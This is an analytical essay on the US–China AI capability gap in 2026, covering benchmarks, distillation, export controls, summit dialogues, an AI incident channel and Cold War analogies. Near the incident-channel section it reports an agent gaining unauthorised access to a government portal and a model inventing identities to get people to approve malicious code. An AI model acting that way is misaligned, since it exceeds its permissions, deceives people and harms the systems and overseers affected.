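The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, estimated in April 2026 that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI 2026). The Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rated it roughly equal to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older. GLM-5.2 matched the hacking skills of Opus 4.6, which the American company Anthropic had released four months earlier.

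The results behind these averages vary widely from test to test. The table gives some of CAISI's scores, in per cent, for GLM-5.2 and the best American model it tested.

| What the benchmark tests | GLM-5.2 | Best American model |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced high-school mathematics (SMT 2025) | 97.8 | 98.7 |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4 | 95.5 |
| Fixing reported faults in public software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 75.3 | 89.6 |
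| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench, unpublished) | 41.7 | 80.1 |
| Turning known browser flaws into attacks (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | 57.2 |

Every model gets nearly everything right on the mathematics test, so the test can no longer distinguish between them. GLM-5.2 did about half as well as the best American model on PortBench, which CAISI keeps private so that developers cannot train on it. Z.ai had claimed that GLM-5.2 ranked between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard coding tests, but on CAISI's private test it scored well below the earlier Opus 4.6.

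Two weeks after CAISI dated its assessment of a six-month gap, many people in Washington thought the gap had almost closed. On 16 July the Beijing company Moonshot AI had released Kimi K3. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, placed it third in the world. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), Kimi K3 also finished above Opus 4.8 in a separate text ranking, and Opus 4.8 had been Anthropic's flagship until June. Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, wrote that the lead seemed to have shrunk from months to weeks for the first time. In late 2022 some experts had put it at three years or more. (Chow's newspaper, the South China Morning Post, belongs to Alibaba, one of China's main AI developers.)

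The Americans soon pulled ahead again. By mid-September, Kimi K3 ranked ninth, behind new models from four American companies, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026).

Government testers had found a wider gap in hacking from the start. In July the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested Kimi K3 on exploiting 41 browser flaws. It never managed to run arbitrary code on the target, which the best American models did for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, against 28.5 for the best American models. The testers ran only a few benchmarks and did not convert the results into a lag in months.

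News reports often give the gap as a percentage, which is harder to interpret. The Next Web (2026) cited a figure of 2.7 per cent from Stanford University in April. Its article *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* reported that Bloomberg Intelligence found a "record-low" gap of 6 per cent in July, after an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year. In October China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave about 3 per cent, also as the lowest on record. The three figures cannot form a trend, because 6 per cent could not have been a record low in July if the gap had been 2.7 per cent in April on the same measure.

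Over the longer term, the American lead has shrunk since 2022, although it widens whenever American companies release a new generation of models. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed closed ones by four to seven months, compared with six to ten at the start of 2025 (The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*). The estimate doesn't directly compare countries, but the strongest open-weight models of 2026 were Chinese.

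### What the months leave out

Companies finish models before releasing them, and outsiders cannot test them until then. *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, a forum post from 2026, gives an example. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, slightly outscored Opus 4.6, released in February, which suggests a gap of under two months. But Anthropic was already using a stronger model, Mythos, internally in February. With Mythos included, the post's estimate rises to about six months. A government worried about its rival's strongest system would care most about models like Mythos, which do not appear in public rankings until they are released.

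The estimated gap also depends on how it is calculated. New models appear every few weeks or months, so a Chinese model rarely has exactly the same score as an American one. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the commentator scaling01 notes that comparing a Chinese model with the nearest American model above or below it will overstate or understate the gap, and prefers to compare smooth trend lines.

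Chinese progress may also depend partly on distilling American models, which means training a model on the answers of a more capable one. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) went further, concluding that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities taken from American models. Dean Ball of OpenAI did not think that distillation explained Kimi K3, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. American models often refuse to help with hacking, so a company that copied their answers would learn least in areas like that. Kimi K3's weakness at hacking is consistent with the accusation but does not prove it.

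If the accusation is largely right, Chinese companies could stay close behind American companies by copying them, but would find it hard to pass them that way. The gap would widen if American companies learned to stop the copying.

### Computing power and export controls

More computing power lets a company train larger models, run more experiments and serve more users. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* found that in one year Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined. This comparison leaves out bigger Chinese companies such as Alibaba, but Lin Junyang, technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that American labs had ten to a hundred times more computing power than Chinese ones (eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*). Private investment in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States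 and $12.4 billion in China, though these figures exclude state money, which is important in China.

Chinese developers have used their limited computing power efficiently. Epoch estimates that Moonshot trained its November 2025 model, Kimi K2 Thinking, with about one eightieth of the computing power that the American company xAI had used for Grok 3 early that year. Kimi K2 Thinking still scored higher. Some of this reflects nine months of progress in methods, which benefited all developers. Even so, a tenfold lead in computing power produces far less than a tenfold lead in capability.

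American export controls are a major cause of the shortage. Washington has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and it also restricts sales of the machines that make them. According to Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, the limits on machines make it more expensive for China to produce chips on the scale that frontier models need, and the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented. Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* (2026) gives a best guess that Chinese labs often use domestic chips to run finished models but rarely to train large ones. Z.ai has trained an image model entirely on domestic chips, so the dependence on foreign chips for training may not last.

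The controls have not fully cut off China's access to American chips. Epoch's trade data suggest that smugglers moved about $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia (Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Chinese companies could also legally rent American chips in foreign data centres, but since 19 November 2026 a US Commerce Department rule has required licences for giving them access to large amounts of this computing power.

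The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) describes the likely effects, citing unnamed people familiar with the companies. Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing power. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November, but the rule could delay it into 2027. Better American safeguards against distillation had slowed that model before the rule took effect, so it will be hard to tell how much of the delay each measure caused. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* reports similar effects.

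A longer interval between releases could leave a lab further behind. Suppose a Chinese lab's new model is four months behind on the day of its release. Just before its next release, the lab would be ten months behind if it releases a model every six months, and sixteen months behind if it releases one every twelve. The national gap would grow less than this because other Chinese labs release models in between.

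American policy therefore accounts for part of the capability gap. Washington had no comparable control over Soviet missile production in the 1960s, when the Soviet Union caught up using its own factories. Controls can delay China's progress, but they also give China a strong reason to develop its own chips and more efficient models. Four days after the rule took effect, Z.ai released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, which it says performs as well as models about three times its size.

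### Use in industry and the armed forces

A country with the best models can still gain less from AI than a rival that uses weaker models more widely. China's developers release most of their models with open weights and charge far less than American companies. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, argues that wide use leads to improvements, which attract more users. By March 2026, developers had made over 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models, the largest family on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Downloads and variants are a poor measure of economic value, though, because many of them may see little use.

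American companies also use Chinese models. The House Homeland Security Committee found that this use was widespread and hard to track, and said that the United States had no open-weight model that could match the Chinese ones on price and performance. Semafor's *China closes the gap in AI race with US* (2026) reports that American systems still do better on benchmarks, while Chinese labs are winning customers on price. *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams, 2026) warns that the American strategy of betting on frontier models may be losing ground as a result.

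The military balance is the one most likely to worry defence ministries, but there is much less evidence about it. *Red Lines*, a 2026 report by the Center for a New American Security in Washington, put Chinese models three to twelve months behind American ones. According to a translation on the Chinese website Huxiu, the report judged them good enough for intelligence analysis and operational planning, but said that their energy use and slow responses had kept the Chinese military from deploying them widely. Neither government publishes enough about its own forces for a comparison.

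### What each government wants

In 2017 China's State Council issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. The plan's goals were for China to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, achieve major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The Communist Party's recommendations for the 2026–2030 five-year plan, published in October 2025, emphasise the use of AI throughout industry, science and government. They also call for extraordinary measures to achieve breakthroughs in chips.

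America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025, describes competition in AI as a race and seeks unchallenged technological dominance. NIST, the standards agency that CAISI belongs to, counts the centre's work among its efforts to "secure and advance American leadership in AI". There is reason for some caution about CAISI's figures, because it measures a lead that its parent agency is trying to preserve, though it publishes its methods and has found Chinese models close behind in several fields.

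Both governments want to lead in AI, but they cannot both lead overall. They could lead in different parts of it, with the United States ahead in frontier models and China in everyday industrial use. In the missile talks, by contrast, Moscow asked for "equal security", which an agreement could in principle give to both sides.

### What parity could mean in AI

The United States and China do not have numerical parity in AI. Their best public models came close to it in July 2026, but their computing power remains very unequal. Numerical parity also requires something to count, and chips are the closest equivalent to missile launchers because they are physical objects that few factories can make. But a country with as many chips as its rival might use them less efficiently, and the same chips also run hospital software and online shops. Equal model scores would not mean equal strength either,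 because the country with more computing power could run more copies of its models at once.

It is also unclear how much a gap of some months matters. Once a nuclear force can survive an attack and devastate the attacker, extra warheads add little, as Gorbachev argued in 1987. AI may have no comparable point after which further gains matter little. If better models speed up the research that produces their successors, a small lead could keep growing even while the trailing country improves quickly. So far, American leads have mostly disappeared within a year, through published research, distillation and Chinese companies' own work. The central question about the gap is probably whether AI research speeds itself up faster than its results spread, which benchmark scores don't measure.

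A model that trails the best American one can already be dangerous in some ways. Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended systems by itself once someone had given it initial access. A criminal could use it for that no matter how far ahead the best American model was.

Of the three senses of parity, equal political standing is the closest to being met. A July 2026 White House paper on science, discussed in Huxiu's introduction to *Red Lines*, treats China as a greater challenger than any the United States faced in the Cold War, because the Soviet economy was so much smaller. American officials do not regard any other country as a comparable rival in AI. But Washington has not recognised China as an equal in AI the way Nixon recognised the Soviet Union in the Basic Principles,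 and its policy of denying China chips makes a similar statement harder to imagine.

An equal ability to retaliate has no obvious counterpart in AI. The most developed attempt to find one is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI company Scale AI. They argue that a state would fear a rival's attempt to build AI far beyond human ability, because the rival might use it to dominate everyone else or might lose control of it, in which case everyone might suffer. A threatened state could therefore disrupt the project by covertly interfering with its computers or, in the extreme case, attacking the data centres. Because both sides would expect this, neither would try to race ahead. The three call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and think it already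 exists.

If this argument is right, a country would not need models equal to its rival's to be safe, because disrupting a large project is easier than building one. China and the United States would have a form of mutual vulnerability while China was still behind, much as the Soviet Union could devastate the United States in 1963 with an arsenal a fraction the size of the American one.

The comparison with nuclear retaliation has an important weakness, because a nuclear power retaliates after an unmistakable attack. Under *Superintelligence Strategy*, a state would have to act first, based on its judgement of what its rival was about to achieve. This is closer to the strike on China's nuclear installations that the Soviet Union considered in 1969. The judgement would also be difficult. Moonshot's Kimi K3 surprised many people in Washington even though the company was well known, and a secret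 government project would be harder to follow.

Sabotage might also cause only a short delay if the other side had copies of its models elsewhere, and an attack on data centres in a nuclear-armed country could start a war. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest reducing these dangers by making clear in advance what would provoke a response and by building data centres away from cities. A defender of the theory could add that deterrence does not need certainty, and that a delay of a few months would matter when the lead itself is only a few months.

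The two countries may also not be equally vulnerable. Stewart cites Epoch research finding that China is more exposed than the United States to disruption of the chip supply, and the November rule lets Washington slow Chinese labs without a covert operation. Officials could estimate how many missiles would survive a first strike, even if they often got the number wrong. But nobody has established what AI capacity each side could disable, how quickly the other could rebuild it, or what would count as provocation, so parity in this sense remains undefined.

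## US–China talks and agreements on AI, 2024–2026

The United States and China have negotiated about AI without agreeing on how far apart their capabilities are. Between May 2024 and November 2026, they promised to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, to hold talks on AI, and to set up a channel for AI incidents. Neither accepted any limit on its models or chips. The promises are vaguer than those in the 1971 US–Soviet agreement on nuclear accidents, and the two governments made most of them during a thaw in relations that could easily end.

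### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Biden and Xi discussed the dangers of AI in Woodside, California, in November 2023, and Xi seemed to favour an emergency channel between the two capitals. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 to follow this up. The United States sent technical experts, while China sent diplomats, who raised American export controls. Four people who attended said the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic, according to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026).

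The two delegations agreed that AI brought both opportunities and serious risks. They issued no joint statement, started no project and wrote no rules, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Singer (2026), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, counts the earlier dialogues as failures. The Americans had come to discuss accidents, and the Chinese wanted to discuss American efforts to hold China back. Similarly, Soviet negotiators in the early 1960s would discuss observation posts only together with nuclear weapons in Germany.

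In Lima that November, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This statement of principle included no means of checking whether either side kept to it. It covers only the decision to use the weapons, so both militaries can still use AI to detect attacks, analyse intelligence and propose targets. An officer with only a few minutes to act on a machine's warning would still formally be in control. Neither government probably gave up much by making the promise. But China made it four months after suspending nuclear arms control talks over Taiwan, and while its arsenal was much smaller than that of the United States.

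The two governments had planned a second round of the AI dialogue, but according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), it never reached the agenda after Trump returned to office in early 2025. Trump escalated a trade war with China that year.

### Beijing, May 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, the first American president to do so in nine years. He and Xi agreed to start a dialogue on AI between their governments. They published no agenda, so the agreement committed them only to talk. Trump said on the way home that they had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails".

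Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, was handling AI as well as trade. He told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors" such as criminals and terrorists. Because these groups have no government that Washington or Beijing needs to avoid offending, they were an easier common enemy than China, the target of Moscow's 1970 proposal on "provocative" attacks.

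Bessent also said that Washington was able to talk to China about AI because "we are in the lead". This is nearly the opposite of the claim that rivals need parity before they can agree. He had an American audience to reassure, as McNamara had when he defended the test ban in the Senate, so the remark is weak evidence of his motives. But it does show that an administration can present a lead over its rival to a domestic audience as a reason for negotiating.

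Fudan University interpreted the summit differently, as the first time the United States had publicly acknowledged China as a peer. This is hard to reconcile with Bessent's statement that the Chinese were "substantially behind us" in AI. But the dialogue may still have given China some of the standing that Moscow valued in the early 1970s.

### The September texts

Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York on the weekend before Xi's visit to Washington. The Americans proposed a system for the two governments to notify each other of AI incidents that threatened national security. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) had described the planned talks as their first on AI under Trump. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid, in-depth and constructive.

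Xi visited the United States from 23 to 25 September. Each government then published a list of results, with nearly identical passages on AI. Both governments said they had established a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and had agreed to establish a communication channel for incidents. The White House said in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) that the next exchange would happen "by November 2026", while the Chinese version, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), has "in November 2026".

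The two governments also used different names for the technology. The White House said both leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese government kept writing "AI". The difference probably has no practical effect, because Trump uses the two terms interchangeably. If "super intelligence" meant only systems far beyond human ability, the American version of the channel would cover much less than the Chinese one.

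More importantly, neither government defined an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was also unclear what notifications each side would give the other. In mid-November there was still no public information about who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The table compares the channel with the 1971 accident agreement.

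| | Accident agreement, 1971 | AI incident channel, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Form | One signed agreement with nine articles | A sentence in each government's list of summit results |
| What to report | Unexplained nuclear incidents, unidentified objects on warning systems, some missile launches | "Incidents", undefined |
| Duty to report | Yes, at once if an incident might lead to nuclear war | None published |
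| Means | The existing hotline | A new channel, not yet described |
| Duty to act | Make the weapon harmless or destroy it | None published |

In 1971 the American and Soviet governments had working groups that spent months on the details. The September passages are closer to where those talks stood in July 1970, when the two sides had some common ground on accidental war but no finished text. American and Chinese officials could still write rules for the channel as exact as the 1971 agreement. They would have to decide, for example, whether a company's model breaking into a foreign computer counts as an incident, and whether a government must report an incident it would prefer to hide.

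An OpenAI agent got unauthorised access to an Australian government portal in June 2026, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). In August it emerged that an Anthropic model had invented identities and contacted real people to get them to approve malicious code. If an American model did something similar to a Chinese government system, officials in Beijing might mistake it for an American attack. A quick explanation would help them even if the model were years ahead of any Chinese one.

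Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, classes the September measures as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that reduce secrecy and help rivals communicate, so that an accident is less likely to escalate. Lonergan does not consider them arms control, because they have no enforcement or verification and, in Lonergan's judgment, would not restrain either country's AI or change the balance between the two.

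This judgement seems right, and it also explains why the measures were possible. If a channel leaves the balance unchanged, the country that is behind need not fear a lasting disadvantage from it, and the country that is ahead keeps its lead. Lonergan also attributes the measures to shared concerns, especially about AI in decisions on nuclear weapons. The Chinese government warned in a 2021 position paper that military AI could deepen strategic miscalculation and escalate conflicts. It also worries that AI could threaten the Communist Party's rule, a concern Washington does not share.

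### Shenzhen, November 2026

Bessent set out Washington's aims for the dialogue in a speech in New York on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgement in command. He said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue.

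Trump and Xi met there for about an hour on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". Later in the interview he put it more narrowly, saying that no major military operation should start without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

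If Bessent's account is accurate, the understanding is wider than the one in Lima because it goes beyond nuclear weapons. It is also weaker in one respect, because the two presidents spoke in Lima of human "control", and a human can be "involved" in a decision without controlling it. Bessent did not define a "major" operation, so the promise might not cover a drone that picks its own target in a small clash. It is also unclear whether Beijing would describe the understanding in the same way. AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) reports a public statement by Chinese officials that the two sides had agreed to map out an action plan for their relationship, but it mentions no Chinese statement on military AI.

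The dialogue session due in November had not taken place by the 17th, and it is unclear whether officials held one before the month ended. Trump said that he and Xi had talked about AI in Shenzhen. The governments may count that conversation as the promised exchange, but the two presidents spoke for only an hour and also discussed trade and oil, so they could not have settled how to test models or when to send an alert.

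### Whether this is détente

As with the agreements of the 1970s, evidence of better relations has to come from outside the AI promises, and there is a fair amount of it. The presidents met three times between May and November 2026 and expected to meet again in Miami in December. In Shenzhen, Xi greeted Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

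Trade has improved since 2025 as well. The two governments reached a truce in South Korea that year, and in September 2026 they extended it by two months, to 10 January 2027. They have also agreed to cut tariffs on about $30 billion of goods from each country, and a joint Board of Trade held its first meeting on 13 November. The American war with Iran has not stopped the two governments from cooperating, and in September both called on Iran to honour its commitment not to develop nuclear weapons.

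Both governments say they want a "constructive" relationship of "strategic stability". In the missile talks of the 1980s, "strategic stability" meant that neither side had much reason to strike first. Xi now uses it for the whole relationship. In China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), he describes it as cooperation with competition "within proper limits". The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) records that the White House endorsed the phrase in May "on the basis of fairness and reciprocity". By September the Chinese wording also included "respect". The Council on Foreign Relations argues that the two governments define the phrase differently. The United States and the Soviet Union also differed over the meaning of "unilateral advantage", which they promised not to seek in the Basic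 Principles of 1972.

The improvement in relations has not extended to AI. In May the US Commerce Department reportedly approved sales of the H200, Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, to about ten Chinese companies. But an American rule restricting Chinese companies' use of advanced chips abroad took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The United States had also just signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine other countries. When a reporter asked whether the agreement would affect the summit, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning objected to "closed, exclusive" circles but said only that the two sides were in contact about the meeting, according to China News Service. China complained about both measures but still held the summit, much as Brezhnev received Nixon in May 1972 while the United States was fighting North Vietnam.

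The two governments also disagree about who should make rules for AI. In September Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. According to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026), his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and Washington has asked the G20 not to govern AI. The Chinese government wants the United Nations to be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). This dispute rules out a joint push for worldwide rules, at least for now, but leaves room for bilateral agreements. Kratsios also said in his statement that the United States was committed to dialogue.

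Taiwan is the greatest danger to the thaw. Fortune (2026) reported that on the eve of Trump's visit in May, the Communist Party's newspaper, People's Daily, called it "the first red line" in the relationship. In September Xi was seeking a halt to American arms sales to the island, according to WPLG's *Trump hails ‘truly great friendship’ with China’s Xi Jinping as summit begins* (2026). In Shenzhen he urged the United States to "keep doing the right thing" or risk setbacks. West Berlin had been a comparable danger for Washington and Moscow, but the four powers signed an agreement on the city just before the accident agreement of 1971. Washington and Beijing have no such agreement on Taiwan. China has already broken off maritime and nuclear talks over the island, and could break off the AI talks too.

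Chinese officials may also want less from the thaw than Brezhnev wanted from détente. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese diplomat, expected the Miami meeting to bring stability rather than big progress, "and that's enough". Shen also said Beijing had learned to keep its promises step by step rather than all at once. Holding back gives Beijing some leverage over Washington. Rare-earth shipments remain far below their level before the trade war escalated, and China has made only a fraction of the non-soybean farm purchases it promised.

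US–China relations have eased, and both governments are pursuing this as policy, which meets the basic definition of détente. But the easing is only about a year old and has settled little. If the standard is May 1972, Ng's phrase "fragile rapprochement" is a fairer description than détente. The standard of 1970 is more useful here. That summer, Kissinger thought Washington and Moscow were on a collision course in the Middle East, yet their delegations made most of their early progress on preventing accidental war. By that standard, US–China relations in 2026 are good enough for an agreement on incidents.

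### Warnings without limits

The timing of these talks matches changes in political relations better than changes in the capability gap. The two governments talked about AI in 2024, after Biden and Xi had repaired relations, stopped in 2025 during the trade war, and started again in 2026 under the truce. The gap remained a matter of months throughout.

Fear of the technology may have done as much as better relations to bring about the talks. The truce dates from 2025, but the presidents agreed to a dialogue on AI only in May 2026, shortly after Bessent had described "a step change in the power of one large language model". The Beijing visit was also the first chance since the truce to announce a dialogue at a summit in either country, so the two causes are hard to separate. Most likely, better relations made talks possible and more dangerous models made them seem urgent.

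The two governments have made no similar progress on limits. When several heads of American AI companies called in September for stricter regulation of frontier models, Trump dismissed fears about AI as a "sick conspiracy" to help China. Chinese leaders and state-backed media treated the warnings as "fearmongering" meant to help the United States, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*. In the 1960s Moscow refused a freeze because it would have preserved an obvious American lead. In AI, each government suspects that restraint would favour the other, and the country that is ahead is at least as reluctant as the one behind. The gap between them may be part of the reason they have not agreed on limits, but neither is known to have proposed a limit to the other.

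The United States and China also had no AI equivalent of SALT. The 1971 accident agreement came out of talks on limiting missiles, which gave both sides a reason to keep their experts negotiating. The US–China dialogue grew out of trade negotiations, and Bessent and He Lifeng were discussing tariffs at the same time. If the trade truce lapses in January, the AI talks could lapse too.

The connection with trade also makes it tempting to exchange safety measures for chips. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) advises Washington to walk away if Chinese officials want only that exchange, because a government that tests its models only as a favour to a rival will do it half-heartedly. Sheehan thinks binding agreements are probably out of reach for now, and proposes that each country make its own models safer and tell the other how it tests them. Fudan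 University takes nearly the opposite view, calling chips the most readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity in the dialogue. Sheehan's objection is convincing for safety testing, which depends on effort that outsiders can't easily check, but weaker for limits on chips or computing power. In 1972 Washington and Moscow traded limits on missile defences for a freeze on launchers, and neither had to believe that the other was sincere.

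## Proposals for an AI agreement between unequal sides

Neither Washington nor Beijing is known to have proposed a limit on AI to the other, but people outside the two governments have proposed several. Most of them want a pacing agreement, under which both countries would slow the development of frontier models. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking Washington to support an international effort to develop the tools for this, according to *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). An earlier proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), goes further. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition to restrict the scale of AI training and halt dangerous research, while people could keep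 using existing AI.

Few observers expect such an agreement soon. *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal* (Campbell, 2026) calls a sweeping slowdown unlikely. *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous* (Gewirtz and Sheehan, 2026) says the two countries are not ready to slow down but have plenty to discuss. Writers who see the capability gap as the obstacle disagree about whether Washington should wait for the gap to close, widen it, or threaten to widen it.

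### When a freeze suits both sides

An invented example shows how much depends on what each government expects. Suppose the United States and China are racing for advanced AI worth 100 in total, with a 20 per cent chance that the race ends in disaster and both get nothing. A freeze would remove that danger and divide the 100 according to today's positions, with 70 for the United States and 30 for China.

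In this example, a freeze gives America 70 and China 30, while racing carries a 20 per cent chance that both get nothing. If both governments expect a successful race to end 70 to 30 as well, racing is worth 56 to America and 24 to China. Both then do better with the freeze, although it keeps China behind. If both instead expect China to catch up and the race to end 50 to 50, racing is worth 40 to each, and China will refuse a freeze that gives it 30, even though the gap today is the same.

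If China refused that freeze, the two countries could still reach a different agreement. Both would be better off with a 55 to 45 split than with a race, but the United States would have to either give up part of its lead or keep it and compensate China, perhaps with chips.

The two governments may also disagree about who will win. If America expects 70 out of 100 for itself and China expects 50, their expectations add up to 120. At a 20 per cent risk they need at least 56 and 40, which add up to 96, so a narrow range of bargains remains. At a 10 per cent risk they need at least 63 and 45, which add up to 108, so no division of 100 can satisfy both.

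| Chance of disaster | America expects | China expects | America needs | China needs | Is a bargain possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 70 | 30 | 56 | 24 | Yes, including 70–30 |
| 20% | 50 | 50 | 40 | 40 | Yes, but not 70–30 |
| 20% | 70 | 50 | 56 | 40 | Yes, if America gets 56 to 60 |
| 10% | 70 | 50 | 63 | 45 | No |

With these mismatched expectations, agreement is possible only when both sides put the risk at about 17 per cent or more. If America puts it at 20 per cent and China at 10, they need 56 and 45 per cent respectively, which add up to slightly more than 100.

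Such disagreements are likely in AI. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, expect governments to reach different conclusions about the balance because AI is hard to measure. But they also argue that a race could cause humanity to lose control of AI altogether. A government that accepted this would have a strong reason to make an agreement. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) likewise argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

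The example is greatly simplified. A real freeze would not remove all danger, and two governments that both want to be first may find it hard to share what they are competing for.

### Waiting for China to catch up

China Books Review's *Before parity* appeared shortly before the May 2026 summit, when Anthropic's Mythos model had just alarmed both governments with its ability to find software flaws. The essay compares China with the Soviet Union and argues that a credible conversation about "governance and control" won't be possible until Beijing has comparable capabilities.

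The essay recommends that, in the meantime, Washington use its temporary lead to set rules that would later apply to China too. For example, when a new model crossed a defined threshold, there would be a pause in which others could repair their defences. Beijing would promise to show the same restraint if a Chinese model ever moved ahead. In return for Chinese restraint, Anthropic's engineers could use Mythos to check the software of some important Chinese firms.

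The Soviet record gives good support to the essay's claim when it is applied to arms limits. Moscow refused a missile freeze in 1964, would not agree at Glassboro in 1967 to a date for talks, and froze its launchers only after it had caught up. But the claim is wrong about agreements in general, because the Soviet Union agreed to the hotline and the test ban when it was far behind. A defender could fairly reply that a hotline does not control anything and that the test ban left both arsenals free to grow.

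By the time Moscow was willing to discuss limits on MIRVs, it was too late for the test ban that might have stopped them. Moscow might well have refused an earlier ban because it was behind, in which case the delay was unavoidable. The example is still a reason to follow the essay's advice and agree on thresholds early. But the proposed promise from Beijing is weak, because it would require nothing of China today, and Beijing would decide whether to keep it only after taking the lead.

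### Widening the lead

Chris McGuire worked on arms control with Russia during Trump's first term and led policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under Biden. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he accepts that the two countries share an interest in keeping dangerous models away from terrorists, but he thinks Beijing worries more about falling further behind. He expects it to reject meaningful limits as long as it believes it can catch up and does not fear punishment for cheating.

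McGuire therefore proposes "maximum pressure". Washington would close the loopholes in its export controls and allow talks on safety, but refuse to discuss the controls in those talks. He estimates that this could stretch the American lead from eight months to eighteen or twenty-four. He writes that the hacking ability of AI models doubles every four months. At that rate, an eight-month lead means a fourfold advantage and a twenty-four-month lead means a 64-fold one. He argues that Beijing, faced with such a gap, would welcome even modest limits on American AI and would comply with the agreement for fear of being caught cheating.

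In the invented example, pressure would lower China's expectation from 50 to 30, making the 70–30 freeze acceptable to it. But the same pressure would raise America's expectation. If Washington came to expect 90, racing would be worth 72 to it, more than the 70 from the freeze, and it would refuse. McGuire explains why a weaker China would want to limit American AI, but not why a United States so far ahead would agree. Nixon wanted to "hold the line" on MIRVs when only America had them. The best reply to this objection is the ABM Treaty, which limited a technology in which America led, though Congress had left Washington little choice.

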